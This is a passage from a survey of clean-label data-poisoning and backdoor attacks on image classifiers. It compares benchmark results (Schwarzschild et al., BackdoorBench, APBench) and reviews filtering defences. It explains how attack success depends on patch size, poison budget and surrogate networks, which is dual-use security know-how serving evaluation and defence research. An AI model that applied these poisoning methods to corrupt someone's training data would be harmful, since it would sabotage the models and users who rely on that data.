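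Flipping the target image after the poisons were finished had a much larger effect, reducing the success rate of feature collision to 7% and that of Convex Polytope to 40%. The flip was a mild change, used in place of a new photograph of the same object because the objects in CIFAR-10 can't be photographed again.

The success of trigger attacks also depends on the patch's size and design. Enlarging the patch from 3 by 3 to 8 by 8 pixels raised the label-consistent backdoor's success rate from 86% to 100%. Shrinking it from 8 by 8 to 3 by 3 cut the hidden-trigger backdoor's rate from 59% to 20%. When the two attacks swapped patch designs but kept their usual patch sizes, the label-consistent backdoor's rate fell to 2%, while the hidden-trigger backdoor's fell only to 51%.

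Finally, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison budget at 1% and varied the size of the training set. With 5 poisons in 500 images, Convex Polytope succeeded every time and feature collision 46% of the time. With 200 poisons in 20,000 images, both succeeded 76% of the time. With 500 in 50,000, feature collision succeeded 78% of the time and Convex Polytope 26%. The label-consistent backdoor succeeded at most 10% of the time with up to 200 poisons, but 92% of the time with 500. The ranking of these attacks therefore depends on the size of the dataset, even when the budget stays at 1%.

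How much the retests discredit the original claims is open to interpretation. In one version of the abstract, Schwarzschild and colleagues call the impressive published results largely artefacts of inconsistent experiments and say the attacks fail in realistic settings. In the version published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, they write only that the attacks may not generalise to such settings. The milder wording fits the evidence better, because Convex Polytope did best under the more realistic form of transfer learning.

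### The standard test

The benchmark fixes the conditions that had varied between papers. Every poison's perturbation must stay within ε = 8. A fixed random seed assigns the targets and base images, so every attack is tested on the same cases. Victim models train with SGD, normalisation and augmentation. Trigger attacks may use any 5×5-pixel patch.

In the CIFAR-10 transfer-learning test, the victim takes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains only a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each class. The attacker may alter 25 of them. Transfer learning makes sense with so few images because a ResNet-18 reached 80% accuracy this way and only 60% when trained from scratch. In the from-scratch test, the victim uses all 50,000 images and the attacker may alter 500.

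Both budgets are 1% of the training set, but the base images all come from one class, so the attacker alters a tenth of that class. To judge whether this was realistic, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied 5 to 14 images, depending on the class, so the researchers regard a tenth of a class as a large budget. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, a tenth of one class would be 0.01% of the images.

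The second dataset is Tiny ImageNet. For transfer learning, the victim starts with a network pretrained on the first 100 classes and trains a new final layer on the other 100. For from-scratch training, the victim uses all 200 classes. The attacker may alter 250 images in either case. That is at most half a percent of the training set but half of the class being poisoned, since each class has only 500 images. This is far more than one source supplied in the Google search.

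The attacker always receives one trained network, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 for Tiny ImageNet. In white-box transfer tests, the victim uses that same network. In black-box tests, the victim uses one of two networks with other architectures, and the score is the average over both. For from-scratch training on CIFAR-10, the victim trains a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11, so the attacker knows only the first architecture. Each test has 100 trials, except from-scratch training on Tiny ImageNet, which has 25 to limit computation.

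### The scores

All figures are attack success rates in per cent. Witches' Brew has no transfer-learning scores because Geiping and colleagues had not proposed it for that setting.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch: ResNet-18 / MobileNetV2 / VGG11 | Tiny ImageNet transfer, white-box | Tiny ImageNet transfer, black-box | Tiny ImageNet from scratch |
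|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 0 / 1 / 3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 3 / 3 / 1 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 45 / 25 / 8 | – | – | 32 |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 0 / 4 / 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Bullseye Polytope was by far the strongest attack when the attacker had the victim's pretrained network. Aghakhani and colleagues, who developed it, cite the benchmark as independent evidence of this. But when the victim used a different network, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 8.5%, slightly below the hidden-trigger backdoor's. The attack's severity depends on whether the attacker can guess which public network the victim will download.

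The black-box test puts Bullseye Polytope and Convex Polytope at a disadvantage because it gives the attacker only one surrogate, and both attacks are designed to use several. In separate tests, Schwarzschild and colleagues let the attacker make poisons with several network designs. With 50 poisons, this raised feature collision's black-box success rate from 7% to 19.5% and Convex Polytope's from 8% to 22%. With 250 poisons, feature collision's rate rose from 17% to 69%, but a whole class contains only 250 images, so this result shows what is possible more than what is likely. They did not report such a test for Bullseye Polytope, so its score of 8.5% is not necessarily the most that a black-box attacker could achieve.

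Witches' Brew was the only attack that worked well against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Its success rate also varied with the victim's network, at 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The benchmark ranks attacks by their average success rate, here 26%, across one network design that the attacker knew and two that the attacker did not.

The label-consistent backdoor scored close to zero partly because the benchmark's bound of 8 steps also applies to the patch, so the attacker cannot put the usual black-and-white pattern into the training set. The low score is therefore for a very faint patch and is weak evidence about the visible one, which someone inspecting the images might overlook.

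Scores of a few per cent may also include targets the network would have misclassified anyway. The transfer-learned ResNet-18 misclassified about 20% of ordinary test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, roughly 2% of random targets would get the attacker's label without any attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and wrong label from one analysis for this reason. Half of their targets were images that are unusually hard to classify, so the share would be smaller for random targets.

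### How much of a score is chance

Each trial is a success or a failure, so a measured rate differs from the attack's true rate partly by luck. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the measured success rate and $N$ the number of trials. For Witches' Brew on the ResNet-18, $p=0.45$ and $N=100$, which gives $\sqrt{0.45\times0.55/100}\approx0.050$, or 5 percentage points. The true rate probably lies within about two standard errors, between 35% and 55%. If the same rate came from 20 trials, the standard error would be 11 points and the range would run from about 23% to 67%.

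In the Tiny ImageNet from-scratch test, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and Witches' Brew in 32%. With 25 trials per attack, each rate has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 14. The 12-point gap is therefore too small to establish which attack is stronger.

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails in all 20 trials, $p$ is zero and so is the standard error, which would mean that the attack can never succeed. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate $q$ could be and still plausibly produce 20 failures. The probability of 20 failures in a row is $(1-q)^{20}$. Setting it to 5% gives

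$$q=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.14$$

An attack that works 14% of the time would fail in all 20 trials in about one of every 20 experiments. So a defence that stops all 20 attacks may still let through up to about 14% of attacks, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no successes in 100 trials, the upper limit is about 3%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues use a simpler rule for extreme results. If an attack has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, they calculate the standard error as if $p$ were one half, which gives the largest possible value, 5 points for 100 trials and 11.2 for 20. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), which tests a defence, uses a similar rule but gives a worst-case error of only 5.59 points. Several of its other standard errors are consistent with 20 trials. If the extreme results also come from 20 trials, the stated error is half what it should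 be.

More trials reduce the effect of luck but not the differences between experiments. In Geiping and colleagues' own tests, with the same 1% budget but an ε of 16, Witches' Brew succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 45% in the benchmark. The looser bound is an obvious reason for the gap, but it may not be the only one. Han and colleagues followed the benchmark's protocol with an ε of 8, and the attack succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, or 75%. That is almost three standard errors from 45%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Something else in the code or the training must differ, and neither study identifies it. Han and colleagues' 30% for Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet, with models trained from scratch, is compatible with the benchmark's 44% because both numbers are so uncertain.

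### Errors in the published figures

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues also publish the scores on an online leaderboard, which differs from the paper in one important place. It lists feature collision's black-box success rate on Tiny ImageNet as 32%, whereas the paper gives 2%. The paper's appendix reports a standard error of 5 points for this result, the value it uses when an attack has fewer than five successes. An attack with a 32% success rate would have had many more. The 32 is almost certainly a typing error, so the table above uses 2%.

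The second error appears in both the paper and the leaderboard, which give the hidden-trigger backdoor an average from-scratch score of 2.67%. Its scores on the three networks are 0%, 4% and 1%, which average 1.67%, so either the average or one of the three scores is wrong. The error makes no practical difference, because the attack hardly works from scratch in either case.

The appendix also gives different CIFAR-10 transfer-learning scores. In the white-box test, feature collision scores 16% instead of 22%, Convex Polytope 24% instead of 33%, and the hidden-trigger backdoor 2% instead of 10%. Bullseye Polytope's scores are the same in both sets. The higher figures are probably the right ones, because they match the leaderboard and Schwarzschild and colleagues' separate table on dataset size.

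### What the benchmark leaves out, and who uses it

The benchmark ranks attacks and does not test defences. Its leaderboard has no columns for the attack success rate after a defence, the remaining clean accuracy or the number of images removed. It lists only the six attacks from the paper, so MetaPoison and the later trigger attacks are missing. Anyone adding an attack must put all 100 sets of poisons online so that others can check the result.

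Defence researchers have nevertheless adopted parts of the benchmark. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which introduced the filter EPIC, used the benchmark's 100 combinations of target and base images to test Bullseye Polytope. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 86 of them, almost the same as in the original benchmark, although the attacker could now alter 500 of 50,000 images. For feature collision, the same paper used only the first 20 combinations and replaced the strict bound of 8 with a softer penalty, because the strict bound greatly weakens that attack. The attack then succeeded in 40% of trials. Han and colleagues used the benchmark's training settings but cut the number of trials to 20 and added bounds of 16 and 22. Scores from these two studies are therefore not directly comparable with the leaderboard, and not always with each other.

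Xu and colleagues used the benchmark's attacks to question its main measure, the average success rate over random targets. They tried to make a ResNet-18 misclassify each of 100 airplane photographs as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, and repeated every attack with eight sets of starting weights. Witches' Brew succeeded 79% of the time on average, but its success varied widely across the 900 combinations of photograph and wrong class. It succeeded in all eight runs for 59% of them and in three or fewer runs for 17%.

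## Benchmarks for trigger attacks and for attacks on overall accuracy

The 2021 benchmark measures attacks on undefended networks. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a suite for trigger attacks, also measures how well attacks work once the victim applies a defence. But most of its attacks change labels, so its overall results are of limited use for judging defences against clean-label poisoning.

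### How BackdoorBench works

The software has separate modules for attacks, defences, evaluation and analysis, so users can combine attacks and defences freely. Some attacks only poison the training data, while others assume the attacker controls the whole training process, which is much more power than supplying a few images. The defences start from either a poisoned dataset or an already trained model, and many also need a small set of clean images. The project's website has a leaderboard and lets users download the poisoned datasets and trained models, so anyone can test a new defence on the same poisons.

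Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, which covers 43 types of traffic sign) and four network designs, including one transformer. The attacks poisoned 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images. Wu and colleagues report 11,492 attack–defence pairs. All combinations of these settings would give 15,360, and they do not explain the difference.

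Besides clean accuracy and attack success rate, the suite measures *robust accuracy*, the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to their true class. A defence can stop a model from giving the attacker's label without restoring the right one. Wu and colleagues found that this happened least on CIFAR-10 and most on Tiny ImageNet, and they attribute the difference to the number of classes. Clean accuracy probably matters too, since their ResNet classified only 58% of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly and could hardly have done much better on triggered ones.

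A further measure, the defence effectiveness rate, combines the two standard scores:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{CA}})+1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. FLARE, the filter that cut attack success from around 90% to about 10% but also cut clean accuracy from about 95% to around 50%, would score about 0.68, well above 0.5, even though few developers could accept such a large loss of clean accuracy.

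The score also depends on how strong the attack is without a defence. If the attack succeeds only 20% of the time, even a perfect defence scores no more than 0.6. A low score can therefore mean that the defence failed or that there was little to defend against. This is a problem for clean-label attacks because many of them are weak at small budgets. A companion measure, the robust improvement rate, uses the rise in robust accuracy instead of the fall in attack success.

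With 5% of the images poisoned and a ResNet as the victim, most defences weakened most attacks without a large loss of accuracy. BadNets was easy to remove. Blended, which mixes a second picture into the whole image, still worked against most defences on all four datasets, although it dates from 2017. Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. BadNets and Blended both change labels in this suite, so their results are not for clean-label attacks.

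### The clean-label attacks in BackdoorBench

Four of the 20 attacks in the software are clean-label: the label-consistent backdoor; SIG, which adds a wave pattern to the image; ReFool, which adds an artificial reflection; and CTRL, which targets networks that learn from images without labels. The paper's overview table also marks a fifth, Marksman, as clean-label, but the text lists it among the attacks that change labels. The suite does not include the hidden-trigger backdoor, Sleeper Agent or Narcissus, so it cannot test defences against a trigger that never appears in the training data.

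Wu and colleagues examined the label-consistent backdoor on CIFAR-10 most closely and found that it was easier to stop when the attacker poisoned more of the training set. One defence, ABL, sets aside 500 training images whose loss falls unusually fast, then trains the model to unlearn them. With 5% of the training set poisoned, all 500 were clean, so the defence could not work, but at 10% all 500 were poisoned. Fine-tuning the finished model on clean images also changed it much more at 10% than at 5%. The SIG attack showed a similar pattern against ANP, a defence that removes suspicious neurons. ANP removed 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%, and the network stopped grouping the poisoned images together only at 10%.

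Wu and colleagues conclude that heavier poisoning makes poisons stand out more from clean images. For clean-label attacks, a simpler explanation may be that at 10% every training image in the class that the trigger should produce carries the trigger, so the network never trains on a clean one. A clean-label attacker poisons only images from that class, and a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images, exactly the size of one class. The lack of clean images would also explain why the poisoned model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at the 5% budget but only 92% at 10%, since about a tenth of those images belong to the poisoned class.

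Even the 5% budget means half of a class, and Schwarzschild and colleagues considered a tenth large. The three smaller budgets, at 1% to 10% of a CIFAR-10 class, are more realistic. A clean-label attacker runs out of images at 1% of the training set on CIFAR-100 and at 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. This may explain some of the missing attack–defence pairs, but not most.

An attack's success also depends on the strength of its trigger. The label-consistent backdoor became much less successful when Wu and colleagues reduced its patch to below a fifth of full strength. That fits the 2021 benchmark, where the attack almost never worked with a very faint patch. With SIG, a stronger wave at test time generally raised the success rate. An attacker could therefore put a faint wave in the training images and a stronger one in the test images, provided the network can still learn the faint one.

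Results for attacks that change labels do not always carry over to clean-label ones. Wu and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which images to poison in four attacks that change labels. At a budget of 1%, choosing the images that a clean model was least confident about generally worked worse than choosing at random. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite for clean-label attacks.

The first version of BackdoorBench, in 2022, had eight attacks and nine defences. Wu and colleagues had expanded it to 16 attacks and 27 defences by January 2024, and to 20 and 32 by July. The four attacks added between January and July all change labels. The journal version of August 2025 has the same numbers as the July version and mainly adds five more analysis tools. The number of evaluated pairs has stayed at 11,492 since January 2024, so the published comparison has not grown with the software.

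### An audit of 183 defence papers

A shared suite helps only if researchers test their defences on suitable data and attacks. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers that proposed defences against trigger attacks, almost all of them from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2018 and 2025.

Over 73% of the papers evaluated their defence on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Only about 20% used the full ImageNet. The audit's conclusion, however, states that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, which seems inconsistent with its finding that papers most often used three datasets.

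Abad and colleagues found that researchers rarely tested clean-label attacks. Researchers mostly relied on old attacks with visible triggers. The most common were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, although SIG, which is clean-label, was also among the top five. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how well an attack was hidden.

The audit contradicts itself on adaptive attacks. Its introduction states that researchers almost never test defences against an attacker who knows about them, yet it counts about 58% of the papers as having considered such an attacker (roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). The count is more reliable than the introduction's claim, but it does not show how good those tests were. Abad and colleagues warn that considering an adaptive attacker is not enough to show that a defence works.

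Many papers also left out information that a developer would need. Only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run, and fewer than half reported clean accuracy. Nearly 60% of the defences worked on a model after training. Defences that act before training, such as removing or cleaning suspect images, were rare.

Abad and colleagues make 11 recommendations. The most important ones for clean-label poisoning are to

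- test on simple and complex datasets, different families of networks, and both old and recent attacks;
- include attacks that hide in different ways, for example in the pixels or in the network's features, as well as an adaptive attacker;
- report running time, and the effect of the defence when there is no attack;
- repeat each experiment and report how much the results vary.

Abad and colleagues ran each of a set of defences ten times against the same BadNets attack on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but for more than half of the defences the attack's success rate varied a lot between runs. A single run can therefore make a defence look much better or worse than it is.

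They also propose a measure of how consistently a defence performs across datasets, the mean absolute difference score:

$$s_e=\frac{|a_{e,1}-\bar a_e|+\dots+|a_{e,n}-\bar a_e|}{n},\qquad \text{MADS}=\frac{s_1+\dots+s_E}{E}$$

For a given defence, $a_{e,i}$ is the attack success rate in experiment $e$ on dataset $i$, $\bar a_e$ is the average rate over all $n$ datasets, and $s_e$ is the average distance of the datasets' rates from $\bar a_e$. $E$ is the number of experiments. If an attack succeeds 10%, 40% and 70% of the time on three datasets, the average is 40%, the deviations are 30, 0 and 30 points, and the score is 20. Lower scores mean more consistent results across datasets.

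A score of zero means that a defence is consistent, but a defence that never stops any attack would also score zero. The score is therefore useful only alongside the attack success rate and clean accuracy. Using MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Abad and colleagues found only three defences with scores near zero. Two of them had reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to almost nothing, and the third did not work on ImageNet at all.

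Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings. This probably makes some defences look worse than they are, but it also matches the situation of a developer who does not know which attack to tune for. Their experiments included one clean-label attack, Narcissus, and most of the defences performed badly against it on CIFAR-100.

### Poisons that lower overall accuracy

In a clean-label attack on overall accuracy, the attacker slightly alters all or nearly all of the training images. A network trained on them does well during training but badly on ordinary photographs. Researchers call such images *unlearnable* and often present them as protection. Someone could alter their photographs before posting them online, so that a company that collects them without permission cannot train a useful model. Here the "attacker" is the person protecting their own pictures, and the "defender"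 is the company.

Most of these methods give the network a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label more easily than the object in the picture does. In error-minimising noise (EM), the clearest example, the attacker trains a surrogate model and adjusts each image to lower that model's loss, so that the perturbation alone is almost enough to identify the class. A network trained on these images learns mainly the perturbation rather than the features of the object. Ordinary test images lack the perturbation, so the network classifies them little better than chance.

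Another method, targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), alters a picture of a dog until a trained classifier classifies it as something else, such as a frog, but keeps the label "dog". A network trained on such pictures learns to associate features of frogs with the label "dog". Some methods need no surrogate. Linearly separable perturbations (LSP) add random blocks of colour that differ by class, and One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS) changes one pixel in each image.

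*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tests nine of these attacks against eight defences and four common kinds of augmentation. In the main test, the attacker alters every training image in CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8 for most attacks, and the victim trains a ResNet-18 that would reach 94% accuracy on clean data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for six of the attacks, where higher accuracy means a better defence. REM is a version of EM designed to withstand adversarial training, and AR adds patterned random noise.

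| Attack | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG compression | Adversarial training | UEraser-Max | AVATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 21 | 92 | 81 | 83 | 94 | 76 |
| REM | 17 | 92 | 85 | 77 | 92 | 82 |
| TAP | 6 | 11 | 84 | 80 | 79 | 88 |
| LSP | 13 | 65 | 80 | 81 | 93 | 77 |
| AR | 12 | 35 | 85 | 81 | 90 | 89 |
| OPS | 15 | 20 | 78 | 15 | 78 | 66 |

Converting the images to greyscale almost completely undoes EM and REM, whose perturbations depend largely on colour, but barely affects TAP. Heavy JPEG compression discards fine detail and works fairly well against all six attacks, though it also removes useful detail and never brings accuracy above 85%. *Adversarial training* alters each image during training to raise its loss, so that the network cannot rely on faint patterns. It fails against OPS, probably because OPS can change a single pixel by far more than the 8 steps the training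 prepares the network for.

UEraser-Max makes several strongly distorted copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. It has the best results in much of the table, but the same research group developed both UEraser and the benchmark. AVATAR, like the defence of Hong and colleagues, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In Qin and colleagues' own results, CutMix, which pastes parts of images into one another, raised accuracy under OPS from 15% to 65%, although they call ordinary augmentation of this kind ineffective against every attack.

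The defences did less well on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet poisoned with EM, JPEG compression gave 32% accuracy and UEraser-Max 44%, compared with 72% for a model trained on clean data. Stronger perturbations also helped the attacker. On CIFAR-10 poisoned with EM, doubling ε to 16 cut accuracy after JPEG compression from 81% to 56%.

A serious weakness of these attacks is that they need to poison nearly the whole training set. The shortcut doesn't help the network classify clean images, so the network has to learn real features if even a few are present. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) tested three attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 76% to 84% with 5% of the images left clean, and 88% to 91% with 20% left clean. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) presents an attack designed to keep working when a fifth of the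 data is clean, so a defender cannot always count on this weakness.

#### ECLIPSE

AVATAR needs a diffusion model trained on many clean images, and a defender who had those would have little need for the poisoned ones. *ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the requirement to a small clean set, equal to 4% of the training set for CIFAR-10. The defender trains a diffusion model on repeated copies of this set, adds noise to every poisoned image, and uses the model to remove the noise. Some colour-based perturbations survive, so the defender then converts each image to greyscale with 40% probability and adds a little more noise.

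Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes the distributions of poisoned and clean images easier to tell apart, as measured by a standard distance between distributions. The proof does not establish how much noise is enough or how much of the original image will remain after adding it.

Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 84% with ECLIPSE, 79% with JPEG compression, 76% with adversarial training and 27% with no defence. The 61% reported for AVATAR probably understates how well it works. On the eight attacks with figures for both, AVATAR's results are identical to those of ECLIPSE's diffusion step alone, which suggests that AVATAR also had only the small clean set. ECLIPSE's advantage over JPEG compression almost disappeared on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 reached 62.1% with ECLIPSE and 61.9% with JPEG compression.

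Even without an attack, ECLIPSE lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 90%, although JPEG compression lowered it further, to 85%. Under one weak attack, an undefended model had 87% accuracy, while a model defended with ECLIPSE had 77%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, against which ECLIPSE still gave 83% accuracy. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the attacker optimised the poisons on a classifier built from the diffusion model's network and did not work through the denoising process. Adversarial training, which the attack did not target, did equally well. ECLIPSE is also less effective against attacks that do not keep their changes within a fixed bound.

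#### Newer attacks and countermeasures

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 are harder to undo. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training on the altered images gave 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than training on the originals. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) introduces an attack called FUSE. Three specialised defences largely neutralised most earlier attacks, but accuracy remained lower when they were used against FUSE.

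The victim also has new options. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that existing unlearnable data lose much of their effect when the victim starts from a pretrained network, especially with some layers frozen, though it also proposes an attack for that situation. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) works when the protection tool is public. The victim runs a few unprotected images through the tool, trains a model on the before-and-after pairs to reverse the change, and applies that model to the protected images. This restored accuracy almost completely. It would not help against a secret attacker, who has no reason to give the victim access to the attack.

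### What the suites can show about clean-label attacks

| Suite | Clean-label attacks | Share of training images altered | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 benchmark | Four single-image attacks and two trigger attacks | At most 1% | None |
| BackdoorBench | Four trigger attacks among the 20 implemented | 0.1% to 10% | 16 in the main tests; 32 implemented |
| APBench | Nine attacks on overall accuracy, plus two for learning without labels | 20% to 100% | Eight, plus four kinds of augmentation |

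Of the three benchmarks, only BackdoorBench can show whether a defence stops a clean-label trigger, and only for older triggers that appear in the training images. Its results for smaller budgets are the most relevant to real attacks.

All of APBench's attacks are clean-label, which makes it the broadest test of whether a defence can remove faint perturbations. Its results do not carry over directly to single-image attacks, because it scores a defence on how well it restores average accuracy over thousands of test images. A single-image attack barely changes that average, so a defence could score highly and still leave the model misclassifying the one image the attacker targeted.

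None of the three suites tests single-image attacks against a common set of defences. The evidence on those attacks comes mainly from papers that each propose a defence and choose the attacks to test it on.

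## Defences that remove suspect training images

A filter removes suspected poisons from a training set, and the defender trains on the remaining images as usual. Filtering works only if poisons differ measurably from clean images. Most of the filters below measure that difference in a network's features, and EPIC measures it in the gradients. SAGE, the newest, compares images with poisons that an expert has already found.

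### Comparing an image with its neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that is designed to detect the label conflict that feature collision and the polytope attacks create. The filter uses a network that already produces useful features, normally the pretrained one that the defender is about to fine-tune. For each training image, it finds the *k* images with the closest features and removes the training image if its label differs from the most common label among them.

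Suppose a fine-tuning set has 50 images per class, and an attacker has turned five of the ships into poisons so that the network will label a particular frog a ship. The poisons look like ships, but their features lie among those of the frogs. With *k* = 3, a poison's three nearest neighbours could all be other poisons labelled "ship", and the filter would keep it. With *k* = 11, at most four neighbours can be poisons. The other seven are probably frogs, so the filter removes the poison. A real frog in the same spot has at most five poisons among its 11 neighbours, so the filter keeps it. In general, *k* should be more than twice the number of poisons.

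A defender does not know how many images are poisoned, but Peri and colleagues found that a large *k* works. They recommend a value between one and two times the number of images per class. Above that, neighbourhoods start to include images from other classes, and the filter removes too many clean images.

In the original tests on CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons along with 0.6% of the clean images, and all 510 Convex Polytope poisons along with 4.3% of the clean images. Peri and colleagues used only sets of poisons that worked without a defence, and none of the attacks succeeded after filtering. A much simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from the centre of their class, found 509 of the 510 Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons, so Deep k-NN had a clear advantage only against feature collision.

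The filter needs enough correctly labelled images around the poisons to outvote them. When the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes, more attacks got past the filter. Peri and colleagues solved this by duplicating images in the smaller classes before filtering. Duplication cannot help if the target belongs to none of the training classes.

Deep k-NN also has little basis for detecting poisons with ordinary features, such as those made by Witches' Brew. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports that it reduced that attack's success rate only from 25% to 21%, in a training run shortened to 40 passes over the data.

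### Looking for a separate group within a class

Several older filters check each class separately for a second group of images. They were designed to detect attacks such as BadNets, which add a trigger to training images and mislabel them.

The *spectral signatures* filter of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, begins by training a network on the poisoned data. For each class, it then finds the direction in feature space along which the images vary most, and gives image $i$ the score

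$$s_i=\big((f(x_i)-\bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the image's features, $\bar f$ is the class average, and $v$ is a unit vector in the direction of greatest variation. The score is the squared distance from the average along that direction. If a group of poisons lies far from the rest of the class, it increases the variation in its direction, so $v$ points roughly at the poisons and they get high scores. The defender estimates the largest number of poisons there could be, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from every class, and retrains from scratch.

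Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the two groups are far enough apart:

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{p}$$

The left-hand side is the squared distance between the groups' average features, $p$ is the share of the class that is poisoned, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. To satisfy the formula, the averages must be about 8σ apart if 10% of a class is poisoned, and about 24σ apart if 1% is. The filter can succeed at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a few poisons are harder to find than many.

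Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with small coloured marks as triggers, adding mislabelled images to one class of 5,000. When they added 500 poisons, the filter left at most seven in the training set, and the retrained network gave the attacker's label about as rarely as one trained on clean data. In the worst result, from one of the tests with 250 poisons, 57 remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisons, which suggests that training makes the trigger stand out in the features.

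*Activation clustering* also trains a network on the poisoned data and examines the features one class at a time. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reduce the features to ten numbers per image and use k-means, a standard grouping method, to split each class in two. K-means produces two groups even if the class is clean, so the defender needs a further test. The simplest test compares the groups' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class in which 15% of the images were poisoned usually split 85 to 15. A more reliable but slower test is to train a new network without the suspect group and see how it classifies those images. If it gives most of them the same other label, the group is probably poisoned.

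The method sorted 99.97% of images correctly on handwritten digits with a tenth of each class poisoned, and made no mistakes on traffic signs. All of these poisons had wrong labels. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it was labelled as a speed limit. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that even the features of poisons can be hard to separate from those of clean images when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10.

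SPECTRE, a filter from 2021, addresses a weakness in the spectral score. Suppose the clean images in a class have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poisons lie 5 units from the average in the second direction. That is five standard deviations, but the spectral score misses them because the class varies most in the first direction. According to Han and colleagues, SPECTRE *whitens* the features, rescaling them so that clean images vary equally in every direction, and then removes the images that stand out most.

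The rescaling, or whitening, has to use a robust estimate of the clean images' variation, one that the poisons barely affect. If the poisons count fully towards the estimate, whitening shrinks the variation along the direction in which they stand out until that direction looks like any other. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs cases in which filtering never lowers the share of poisons if the defender leaves out either the whitening or the robust estimate.

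### Why correct labels leave less to find

Chen and colleagues suggest that their method works so well because a stop sign labelled as a speed limit looks completely different from real speed-limit signs. The network must also still distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed-limit signs, which keeps their features separate. They add that a network does not need to learn the differences between images within one class.

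Correct labels remove most of the contrast between poisoned images and the rest of their class. A poisoned dog image is a real picture of a dog, unusual only in its faint perturbation or trigger. Dog images already vary in breed, pose and background, so the direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to the attack. The retraining test in activation clustering can fail for a similar reason. A network trained without the suspect images may still recognise them as dogs, in which case the test would pass them as clean.

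Single-image attacks have no repeated trigger. Feature-collision poisons cluster near the target image in feature space, but Witches' Brew poisons have ordinary features and may not form a cluster.

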